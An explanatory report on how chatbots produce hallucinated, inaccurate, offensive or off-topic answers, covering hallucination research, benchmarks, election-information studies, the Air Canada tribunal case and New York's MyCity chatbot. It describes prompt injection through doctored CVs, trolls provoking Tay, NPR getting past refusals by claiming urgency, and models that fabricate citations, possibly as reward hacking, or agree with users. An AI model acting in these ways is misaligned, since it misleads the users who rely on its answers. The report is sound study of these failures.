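# Hallucinated, inaccurate, offensive and off-topic chatbot output: how users elicit it and what it costs companies and users

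## What model abuse means and whom it harms

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Companies have offered them to customers for years. Older chatbots mostly matched each question to a reply that staff had written and approved. Newer ones run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to compose a new reply to each question. Customers can now ask anything in their own words and get an answer made to fit, but the company no longer knows beforehand what its chatbot will tell them.

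Cloudflare, a company whose network screens internet traffic for its customers' websites, announced a filter for language models in March 2024. In *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*, Molteni used the term "model abuse" for a broad range of requests. One kind is prompt injection, specially crafted text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. For example, a job applicant might doctor a CV to sway the software that screens it. The term also covers requests that lead to hallucinations or to inaccurate, offensive, inappropriate or off-topic answers. An ordinary sentence is often enough to elicit these. According to Molteni, model abuse damages the company's reputation and harms users who get unreliable answers.

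Cloudflare sells the filter, which it has since renamed AI Security for Apps. The definition suits the product because it locates the problem in the request, which is what a filter in front of a model can inspect. Cloudflare's product brief, *AI Security for Apps*, also counts using a company's AI for "non-relevant purposes" as abuse.

### Four kinds of output

Suppose a bicycle shop puts a chatbot on its website. Under Molteni's definition, four things can go wrong if "inappropriate" and "offensive" count as one.

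- A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates and presents as fact. A customer asks about a cracked helmet, and the chatbot describes the shop's free crash-replacement scheme. The shop has no such scheme.
- An inaccurate answer is wrong for whatever reason. The shop has cut its return period from 60 days to 30, nobody has deleted the old web page, and the chatbot passes on the 60.
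- An offensive answer insults or demeans someone. A customer complains about a late delivery and the chatbot calls him an idiot.
- An off-topic answer falls outside the task that the shop set. A customer asks for a history essay and the chatbot writes one.

Hallucination and inaccuracy overlap, and writers disagree on whether to separate them. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report for the American research organisation MITRE, treat them as one category, defined as output that contradicts known facts, authoritative sources or the documents supplied to the chatbot. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, separates them. Its *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* lists hallucination as a major cause of misinformation, alongside biased training data and incomplete information. The distinction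 is useful because the two problems need different fixes. Deleting the old web page corrects the error about the return period but not the one about the helmet scheme.

An answer is off-topic when it falls outside the chatbot's task, whether or not it is true. If a customer asks the bicycle shop's chatbot for the capital of Australia and it answers Canberra, the answer is true but off-topic. That answer does the shop almost no harm, whereas the false 60-day return period, which is on-topic, may lead to a dispute about a refund. A filter that checks only the subject of a conversation would block the answer about Australia and let the wrong return period through.

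The four kinds of output also do not cover everything. Stanley and Lettie sorted real incidents into ten categories, including leaks of confidential data and emotional bonds between users and chatbots. Another category is the "performative utterance", in which the chatbot's words commit the company to something it never intended. Their example is a chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1. That reply is polite and on topic for a car seller, and because it is a promise, it is not exactly a false statement.

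### Provocation, honest questions and unprompted output

Bad output arises in three ways. Sometimes a user sets out to get it. Radwan and Deschamps, in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which trolls sent racist messages until it began repeating them. Sometimes a user asks an honest question and gets a bad answer. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, misinformed a passenger about the airline's refund rules. And sometimes a chatbot says something nobody asked it for. In one incident that Stanley and Lettie collected, Meta's AI chatbot commented in a parents' support group and shared details about its own child, which it had made up.

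"Abuse" is a fair word for provoking a chatbot, but a poor one for asking an airline's chatbot about the airline's fares, because the airline meant people to use it that way. The word also doesn't apply to output that no user prompted.

The choice of word also affects the choice of safeguard. In the design that Molteni described, the filter scores every prompt from 1 to 99 for the likelihood of prompt injection, with 1 the most likely, and tags it with categories such as religion or politics. An honest question about refunds should pass this filter even if the chatbot's reply is wrong. Cloudflare did scan replies at that stage, but for things like credit card numbers and software keys. Radwan and Deschamps later described the addition of Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels a prompt safe or unsafe under 13 headings such as hate or violence. Cloudflare was still planning broader control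 over the model's replies. By March 2026, according to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026), a business could define its own forbidden topics and get a relevance score for each prompt. That score measures what a question is about, so it doesn't help predict whether the answer will be true.

Other classifications include failures that involve no attacker. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes misuse and attacks on AI systems as intentional harm. It classes AI failures, failures of human oversight and harm from the way an organisation integrates a system as unintentional harm. In a hypothetical case in OWASP's 2025 entry, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure that it is accurate enough. Patients are harmed and the company loses a lawsuit, although nobody acted maliciously.

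The text of a request may not reveal why the user sent it. Someone who asks a bicycle shop's chatbot for a history essay may be testing it for fun, trying to avoid paying for another service, or unaware that it is meant for questions about bicycles.

### Where failures enter a company chatbot

The language model is only one part of a company chatbot. The company adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. It usually adds retrieval software, which fetches documents for the model to base its answer on. It may also add guardrails, checks outside the model that screen requests or answers and can block or replace them. Stanley and Lettie divide an exchange into six phases, which might run as follows when a customer asks the bicycle shop, "Can I return a pump I have used?"

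1. A guardrail screens the question. It can miss a provocation, or it can block a legitimate request by mistake, which is a false positive. Radwan and Deschamps note that users easily get round lists of forbidden words, while detection that is too broad stops the model from answering legitimate questions.
2. The system may compare the question with a set of subjects for which staff have written approved answers. That keeps the model away from high-stakes matters. A wrong match, or an approved answer that has gone out of date, still misleads the customer.
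3. The system searches the shop's documents and passes the best matches to the model, which composes a reply. Several failures can start here. The search may bring back the wrong page, and Stanley and Lettie point out that the chance of finding all the most relevant documents falls as the collection grows. A system prompt that sets no limits leaves room for history essays. The model may also misstate the page it has been given or fill a gap with an invention, for reasons that go back to how developers train and test it.
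4. A guardrail screens the reply. An insult is there in the words for a classifier to find. A wrong return period reads just like a right one, so the check needs the correct figure to compare it with.
5. A member of staff may review the reply, before or after the customer gets it. A company with nobody to spare for this goes without.
6. The website displays the reply, perhaps beside a disclaimer. Stanley and Lettie report that controlled studies do not support the hoped-for effect of disclaimers, and that hedged wording in the answer itself may work better.

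They compare these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, an old image in safety research. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through where the holes line up. A false answer gets through rather easily when the question is harmless and the reply is polite and on topic, because only checking the reply against the facts would stop it.

### Who bears the cost

A bad answer can harm four parties. The provider is the organisation that develops or commissions the model or AI system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own service, as an airline does with a support chatbot. A company that offers its own model directly to the public is both a provider and a deployer. The other two parties are the user and any third person about whom the chatbot makes a false statement.

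All four appear in the incidents that Stanley and Lettie studied. In June 2024, they searched the AI Incident Database, an open collection of news reports, and found 135 incidents that mentioned chatbots or language models. They kept the 52 in which generated output caused or could have caused a specific harm. A lawyer lost his job after citing nonexistent legal sources from ChatGPT. Air Canada, which had deployed a chatbot, had to pay damages. Providers faced lawsuits. When someone asked Meta's chatbot who was a terrorist, it named a Dutch politician. ChatGPT's claim that it had written students' papers put their graduation at risk.

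The evidence is stronger for lost credibility than for harm to users' wellbeing. Stanley and Lettie judged that most or all of the incidents hurt the credibility of the organisations behind the chatbots, but most reports presumed harm to wellbeing without firm evidence. A collection of news stories also over-represents embarrassing and strange incidents, so it shows what kinds of harm occur but is a poor guide to how often.

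The two harms Molteni describes don't always occur together, either. If the bicycle shop's chatbot tells a customer that he cannot return a pump when he can, the customer loses the price of the pump and the shop keeps the money. Unless somebody notices, the shop's reputation does not suffer. Someone who never took part in the conversation is in a worse position than the customer, because they have no chance to check the answer and may not learn of it until others have acted on it.

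### The OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS

Security teams commonly work from two public catalogues, and neither fits these harms neatly. One is OWASP's top ten risks for applications built on language models, last updated in August (OWASP, 2026). Misinformation ranks seventh, up from ninth. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the entry covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that looks credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or the action of an AI agent (a model that can carry out tasks with software tools).

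Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the OWASP document at length, explains how OWASP arrived at that rank. A vote among practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight, and a record of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, carries the rest. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents, the widest gap of any entry. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, though a count of incidents cannot confirm it. The same databases probably miss a good deal of misinformation too, since a customer who is told the wrong return period is unlikely to file a vulnerability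 report.

The OWASP list treats reputational harm and user harm as consequences, not as separate entries. Its 2025 text on misinformation, for example, includes reputational damage and legal liability among the results. None of the ten entries is named for offensive or off-topic output, though some of it may fall under prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection covers much more than text crafted by an attacker, because it includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

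MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, *ATLAS* (2026), lists reputational harm and user harm under "External Harms", along with financial harm, societal harm and the theft of intellectual property. Reputational harm is a loss of public trust in an organisation, for instance through a scandal. User harm is harm to individual victims rather than to the organisation. But the parent entry describes what an adversary does with access to a victim's system. In ATLAS, hallucination is an opening for attackers, who can look for names of software packages that models tend to invent, publish malicious packages under those names and wait for someone to install them. The Air Canada passenger's case does not obviously fit this scheme, because it involved no attack.

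Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP list and found substantial but uneven agreement, with some OWASP categories underrepresented in ATLAS. FINOS's catalogue for the finance industry uses a single entry, *Reputational harm from offensive or misleading outputs*, whether the system generates such output by itself or somebody manipulates it into doing so, because people attribute the output to the organisation either way.

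## Why a language model answers when it does not know

The best-known explanation of why a model invents an answer when it could reply "I don't know" comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

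Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to a huge collection of text so that it learns which words are likely to come next. In post-training, they adjust this base model to follow instructions and give better answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces false statements even if the text contains none, and that post-training fails to remove them all because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

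### Pretraining produces errors

A model could avoid errors by saying "I don't know" to everything or by reciting its training text, but it would be a poor model of language. The proof concerns models that fit their training text well. It connects writing valid statements to judging whether a statement is valid.

1. Take all plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about birthdays, and split them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Assume that the training text contains only valid ones.
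2. Set a judging test. Half of its statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model as the judge. It gives every statement a probability. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the verdict is "valid". Otherwise it is "error".
4. Compare the verdicts with what the model writes. If an error gets a probability above the threshold, the model will write that error at least that often. If a valid statement falls below the threshold, it sits among a great many errors that also have low probabilities. Whenever the model writes something from that group, it will usually be an error.

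The result is a lower limit on how often the model writes something false:

> error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misjudgement rate is the share of the judging test that the model gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where every correct date has 364 incorrect alternatives. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the model's output and the training text in the share of statements that the model rates above the threshold. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better simply by scaling those probabilities up or down. If a model misjudges 10% of birthday statements and δ is close to zero, the minimum share of false statements among the birthday statements it writes is just under 20%.

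Spelling follows patterns, so a good model seldom misjudges it, but no pattern lets a model work out a date of birth it has never read. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum hallucination rate for base models, roughly equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

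The rule uses a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. A birdwatcher who has recorded many species only once can expect to see many new ones, and a text in which many facts appear only once probably leaves out many others. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of the rule in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it did not allow for users' questions or for "I don't know" as an answer. The newer version subtracts some corrections, the largest of which shrinks as the training data grows, from about 12 percentage points for a million examples to about 1.5 for a hundred million.

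The proof treats facts as random, with one right answer and one way of writing it. It also depends on calibration, a condition that *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, makes explicit when restating the 2023 result. A finished chatbot does not have to be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated by the proof's definition. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

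Missing facts are only one source of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the answer was in the question. Models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text and make errors on questions unlike anything in it.

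### Tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, and some methods do reduce hallucination. But developers also want good scores on public benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for it, though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Under grading like this, a model, like a student taking an exam, scores higher on average by guessing than by leaving a blank.

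The remedy they propose is an old one from human exams, a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is the confidence that the examiner wants before anyone answers. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t). That is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.)

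| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, wrong answers cost 3 | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, even guessing a birthday at random scores better on average than abstaining. With the penalty for wrong answers, a model that is 60% sure scores better on average by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in each question, so that the model can take it into account when deciding whether to answer. They would do this in the main benchmarks rather than add another hallucination test.

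Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this in the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions each, with and without a simple safeguard that had the model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Without the safeguard, GPT-5 got 49% right and about 44% wrong. With it, GPT-5 got 42% right and about 14% wrong. Most people who rely on the answers would welcome that trade, but GPT-5 would drop on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. The other three models also lost accuracy with the safeguard.

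When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. The comparison is less clean at a penalty of zero, where the safeguard chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues report that at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher. They concede that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so good behaviour under a stated rule may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

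### Current error rates

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, already scores abstention separately. It covers fields such as law, health and business, and tests what a model can recall without a search tool (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The net score runs from −100 to 100. A right answer raises it, a wrong answer lowers it by the same amount and abstention leaves it unchanged, which is the rule above with t at 0.5.

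When Artificial Analysis launched its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in November 2025, it found that leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and 79% of answers right. The progress is larger than the difference in scores, because the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

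Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. In December 2026, two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%. In April, the lowest rate on the older set of questions was 17%, for Grok 4.20. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third in December with 8%.

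A model with the highest net score can also fail to abstain when it should. Claude Fable 5.2's two figures imply that it got about 12% of all questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right, so it usually gave a false answer when it lacked the correct one.

*KGHaluBench* (February 2026), a benchmark, separates knowledge from willingness to guess more directly. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described the people and things in its questions correctly in 38.8% of cases. Llama hallucinated in 30% and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained more. However, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, and a shop's chatbot that did so would not be much use.

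### Objections to the explanation

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the claim that rewards cause guessing. According to the paper, a model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. It only computes the next word, and incentives can change the style of its text but not the fact that it must produce text. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but "I don't know" is also a sequence of words, and training can make it more or less likely. Without this effect of training, the difference between Llama and Gemma would be hard to explain.

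Another objection comes from the theory of computation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. This conflicts less with Kalai and colleagues than it seems to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model and the true answer as a hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues accept "I don't know" as valid. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the middle position that some hallucination is unavoidable and grading adds to it.

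The weakest part of this explanation is the claim that right-or-wrong grading causes models to guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under such grading, and developers plausibly select models by their scores under it. But the researchers' experiment changed the wording of the questions and not the training, so it cannot show that the grading caused the guessing.

### Requests that raise the risk

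The first argument implies that models will make more mistakes about obscure facts. They rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears in the training text many times. But a bicycle shop's return period may appear on only one web page, or may have changed since the developer collected the text. A model trained on thousands of other shops' policies can still produce a plausible one. One would therefore expect a support chatbot to invent company policies if it has only its training to rely on.

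Questions with a false premise are harder still, because no direct answer is right. If a customer asks how to claim under the bicycle shop's nonexistent crash-replacement scheme, the chatbot has to correct the customer. People ask such questions in good faith. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used CREPE, a collection of real questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. The models it tested answered these as fluently as the sound ones. Asking the models directly whether a premise was true helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and the faulty ones 0.84.

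*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as those about a property of something that does not exist, the model invented an answer 69.1% of the time and abstained 30.9% of the time. Comparable small models did far better on the same questions, by 42.7 percentage points for Gemma, 56.4 for Llama and 61.8 for Ministral, so the failure is not common to all small models. The tested model wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

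Models also agreed with false claims more often when the user took them more firmly for granted, according to earlier work on health questions cited in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026). One likely reason is that developers often post-train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* calls the result sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. A customer who insists that the return period is 60 days may therefore get a different answer from one who asks how long it is.

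### An experiment on requests for citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that asking a chatbot for its sources, as a careful user might do to get a more reliable answer, can increase the chance that it makes something up. The experiment used 900 questions about US case law, computing-related science and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had obscure ones and a third had none, so any citation a model gave for the last group had to be false. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis plan before putting the questions to any model.

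In the main comparison, Naboulsi tested twelve openly available models, three of them base models and the rest at various stages of post-training, and changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised the fabrication rate in the post-trained models and lowered it in the base models. The two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. The difference fell to 41.5 points when Naboulsi added three more models, including a base model that also fabricated more when asked for sources.

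Longer answers can contain more mistakes, so Naboulsi included prompts that asked for long answers but not for citations. Asking for citations still had a larger effect than asking for length, by 28.4 points in a corrected analysis and 12.6 points in the preregistered one. Across all conditions, fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it.

These results fit the idea that training rewards answers which look well sourced. Naboulsi built a simple scoring model that used only surface features of citations, not whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations. But another registered prediction, that fabrication would rise most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, failed. Naboulsi concedes that the models may have been following the instruction to cite, and that only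 an experiment which changes the reward during training could settle the question. The models were also smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a single person labelled the answers used to validate the automated judge.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval is the obvious remedy for obscure facts. Once the model has the shop's returns page, it no longer matters how often the return period appeared in the training text. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucination.

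Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still favours an answer over "I don't know" when a search finds nothing useful. Retrieval also may not help with miscounted letters or unclear questions. For example, someone who asks about phones and means landlines may get an accurate answer about mobiles. Retrieval does not correct outdated pages either, such as the shop's old returns page.

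Specialised products also hallucinate. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in commercial legal research tools, even though these tools search a database of case law before they answer.

### Seven chatbots on how to vote

Voting rules are a hard test for retrieval because they differ from state to state and the dates change with each election. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The American broadcaster NPR reported on it in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The researchers took their main questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so most of the test consisted of questions voters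 really ask.

In October, the nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026), reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of that month's answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The full study, which also covered candidates and races, had by then collected 151,872 answers. These cited plenty of sources, about ten each.

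The services also failed to answer some questions. When asked in Spanish about voting, they returned a refusal, an error message or nothing 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

A separate test in September supports this. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. ISD judged that 12% could seriously mislead voters. Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day in two answers. The 29% is not comparable with the nonprofit's 13.9%, because incomplete or unclear answers make up more than half of it.

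Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) includes the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit responded that it had compared Claude's answers from that interface with answers from the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

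NPR also ran its own test, posing as three different voters and asking Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had listed candidates for at least some of these voters. OpenAI objected that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and does not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection is reasonable for NPR's test, but it does not explain wrong answers to autocomplete questions.

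Anthropic said that Claude's lists answered the criteria in NPR's prompts and that it had since updated Claude's default instructions. It also said that requests for voting recommendations made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September. That figure excludes people who only asked when and how to vote. Meta said it had spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over the past decade. SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not respond.

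## Air Canada and New York City: chatbots that misstated their owners' rules

A voter can check a chatbot's answer against the election office's website, but a customer who asks an airline's chatbot about the airline's fares is already on the official website and has little reason to look further. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia had to decide who should pay when such a chatbot gave a wrong answer.

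### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to Moffatt's screenshot, which tribunal member Rivers (2024) quotes in the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149).

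The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the website. That page contradicted the reply, stating that the discount did not apply to requests made after the trip.

Moffatt paid 794.98 Canadian dollars to fly out and $845.38 to fly back. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that the two discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November and later sent the airline the screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt got no refund and claimed $880.

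Rivers treated this as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means causing someone a loss through a careless false statement. A claimant has to prove five things:

1. The other party owed the claimant a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. It made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement. The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's policy.
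3. It was negligent in making the statement. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase news reports often attribute to the airline, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of it.

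The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. It did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. It cited terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but never produced them. It also wanted to deduct a $200 coupon that Moffatt had not accepted.

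### How Rivers calculated the award

Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted the $380 that Moffatt remembered from the phone call. Taxes and airport charges were extra.

| Canadian dollars | Outbound | Return | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price Moffatt paid | 794.98 | 845.38 | 1,640.36 |
| Bereavement fare | 380.00 | 380.00 | 760.00 |
| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 67.12 | 129.24 |
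| Sales tax | 22.11 | 58.13 | 80.24 |
| Price with the discount | 464.23 | 505.25 | 969.48 |

On these figures, Moffatt overpaid by $670.88. Rivers awarded $650.88 because of two $10 errors, one in the total Moffatt had paid and one in the discounted outbound price. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the order to $812.02.

Such damages are meant to put the claimant where they would have been without the false statement, not to make the company keep a promise. Without the chatbot's reply, Moffatt might not have flown at all, in which case the loss would be harder to calculate. Rivers avoided this difficulty by treating the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights, so Moffatt received roughly the discount the chatbot had described.

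### What the decision does not settle

This tribunal's decisions do not bind any court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case on written evidence. In an email to other specialists, the law professor Hedley (2024) called *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, but worth discussing because many similar cases would probably follow. As of June 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) had found no similar decision in the United States. It added that state legislatures might rule out the defence that a chatbot is a third party, and cited AB 316, a 2025 California law on civil claims over harm from AI systems.

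The decision also does not establish that a language model wrote the reply, because the tribunal heard no evidence on how the chatbot worked. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, an Air Canada spokesperson said that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI was available. *A Word of Caution*, by the Canadian law firm McMillan, suggests that the chatbot may have matched keywords to prewritten replies, one of which was wrong or out of date. If so, the reply was inaccurate but not a hallucination.

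Rivers held that Air Canada was responsible for the information whatever its source. The source could still matter in deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A company that posts an outdated script has plainly overlooked something, but one whose language model goes wrong despite thorough testing could argue, as Air Canada never did, that it took every precaution anyone reasonably could.

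### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City's business chatbot ran on a language model that Microsoft supplied through its Azure cloud service. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched it in October 2023. In the announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, the New York City Mayor's Office promised business owners easier access to "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

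Five months later, reporters from the nonprofit newsroom The Markup asked it the kind of question that a business owner might ask. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, published in March 2024, includes these answers, one of them from a housing lawyer's own test:

- Landlords need not accept tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. In fact, city law bars them from rejecting people because of where their rent money comes from, except in some small buildings that the owner or the owner's family also lives in.
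- Landlords may lock out a tenant. The law forbids this once the tenant has lived there for 30 days.
- Restaurants may refuse cash. A city law of 2020 requires businesses to accept it.
- Employers may take workers' tips. They may not, although they can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage.

The chatbot's answers were inconsistent. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but ten staff members who asked the same question all got the wrong answer. An official who asked only once might have missed the error.

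The Associated Press ran its own test the following week. As Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, the chatbot suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it assessed the damage and told its customers. Microsoft said it was working with the city to ground the answers in official documents, which suggests that retrieval had not been grounding them reliably. Los Angeles had been more cautious and used chatbots with closely curated content and no large language model.

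Adams conceded that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that new technology improves by having its faults found in public. Kevin Kim, a city commissioner whose department helped launch the chatbot, had taken a stricter view a few weeks earlier. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) quotes him as saying of the Air Canada case, "That can't happen to government."

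The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. The city improved some answers and seems to have limited the questions it would answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had come across the reporters' findings and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that the beta test had ended.

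Mamdani was trying to close a $12 billion budget gap and admitted that the saving would barely reduce it. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes the chatbot as a symbol of waste under Adams. The chatbot was also a small part of the spending on MyCity, the wider overhaul of the city's digital services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* estimates that the city spent $100 million on MyCity and concludes that it managed the project poorly.

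### What a misled business owner could recover

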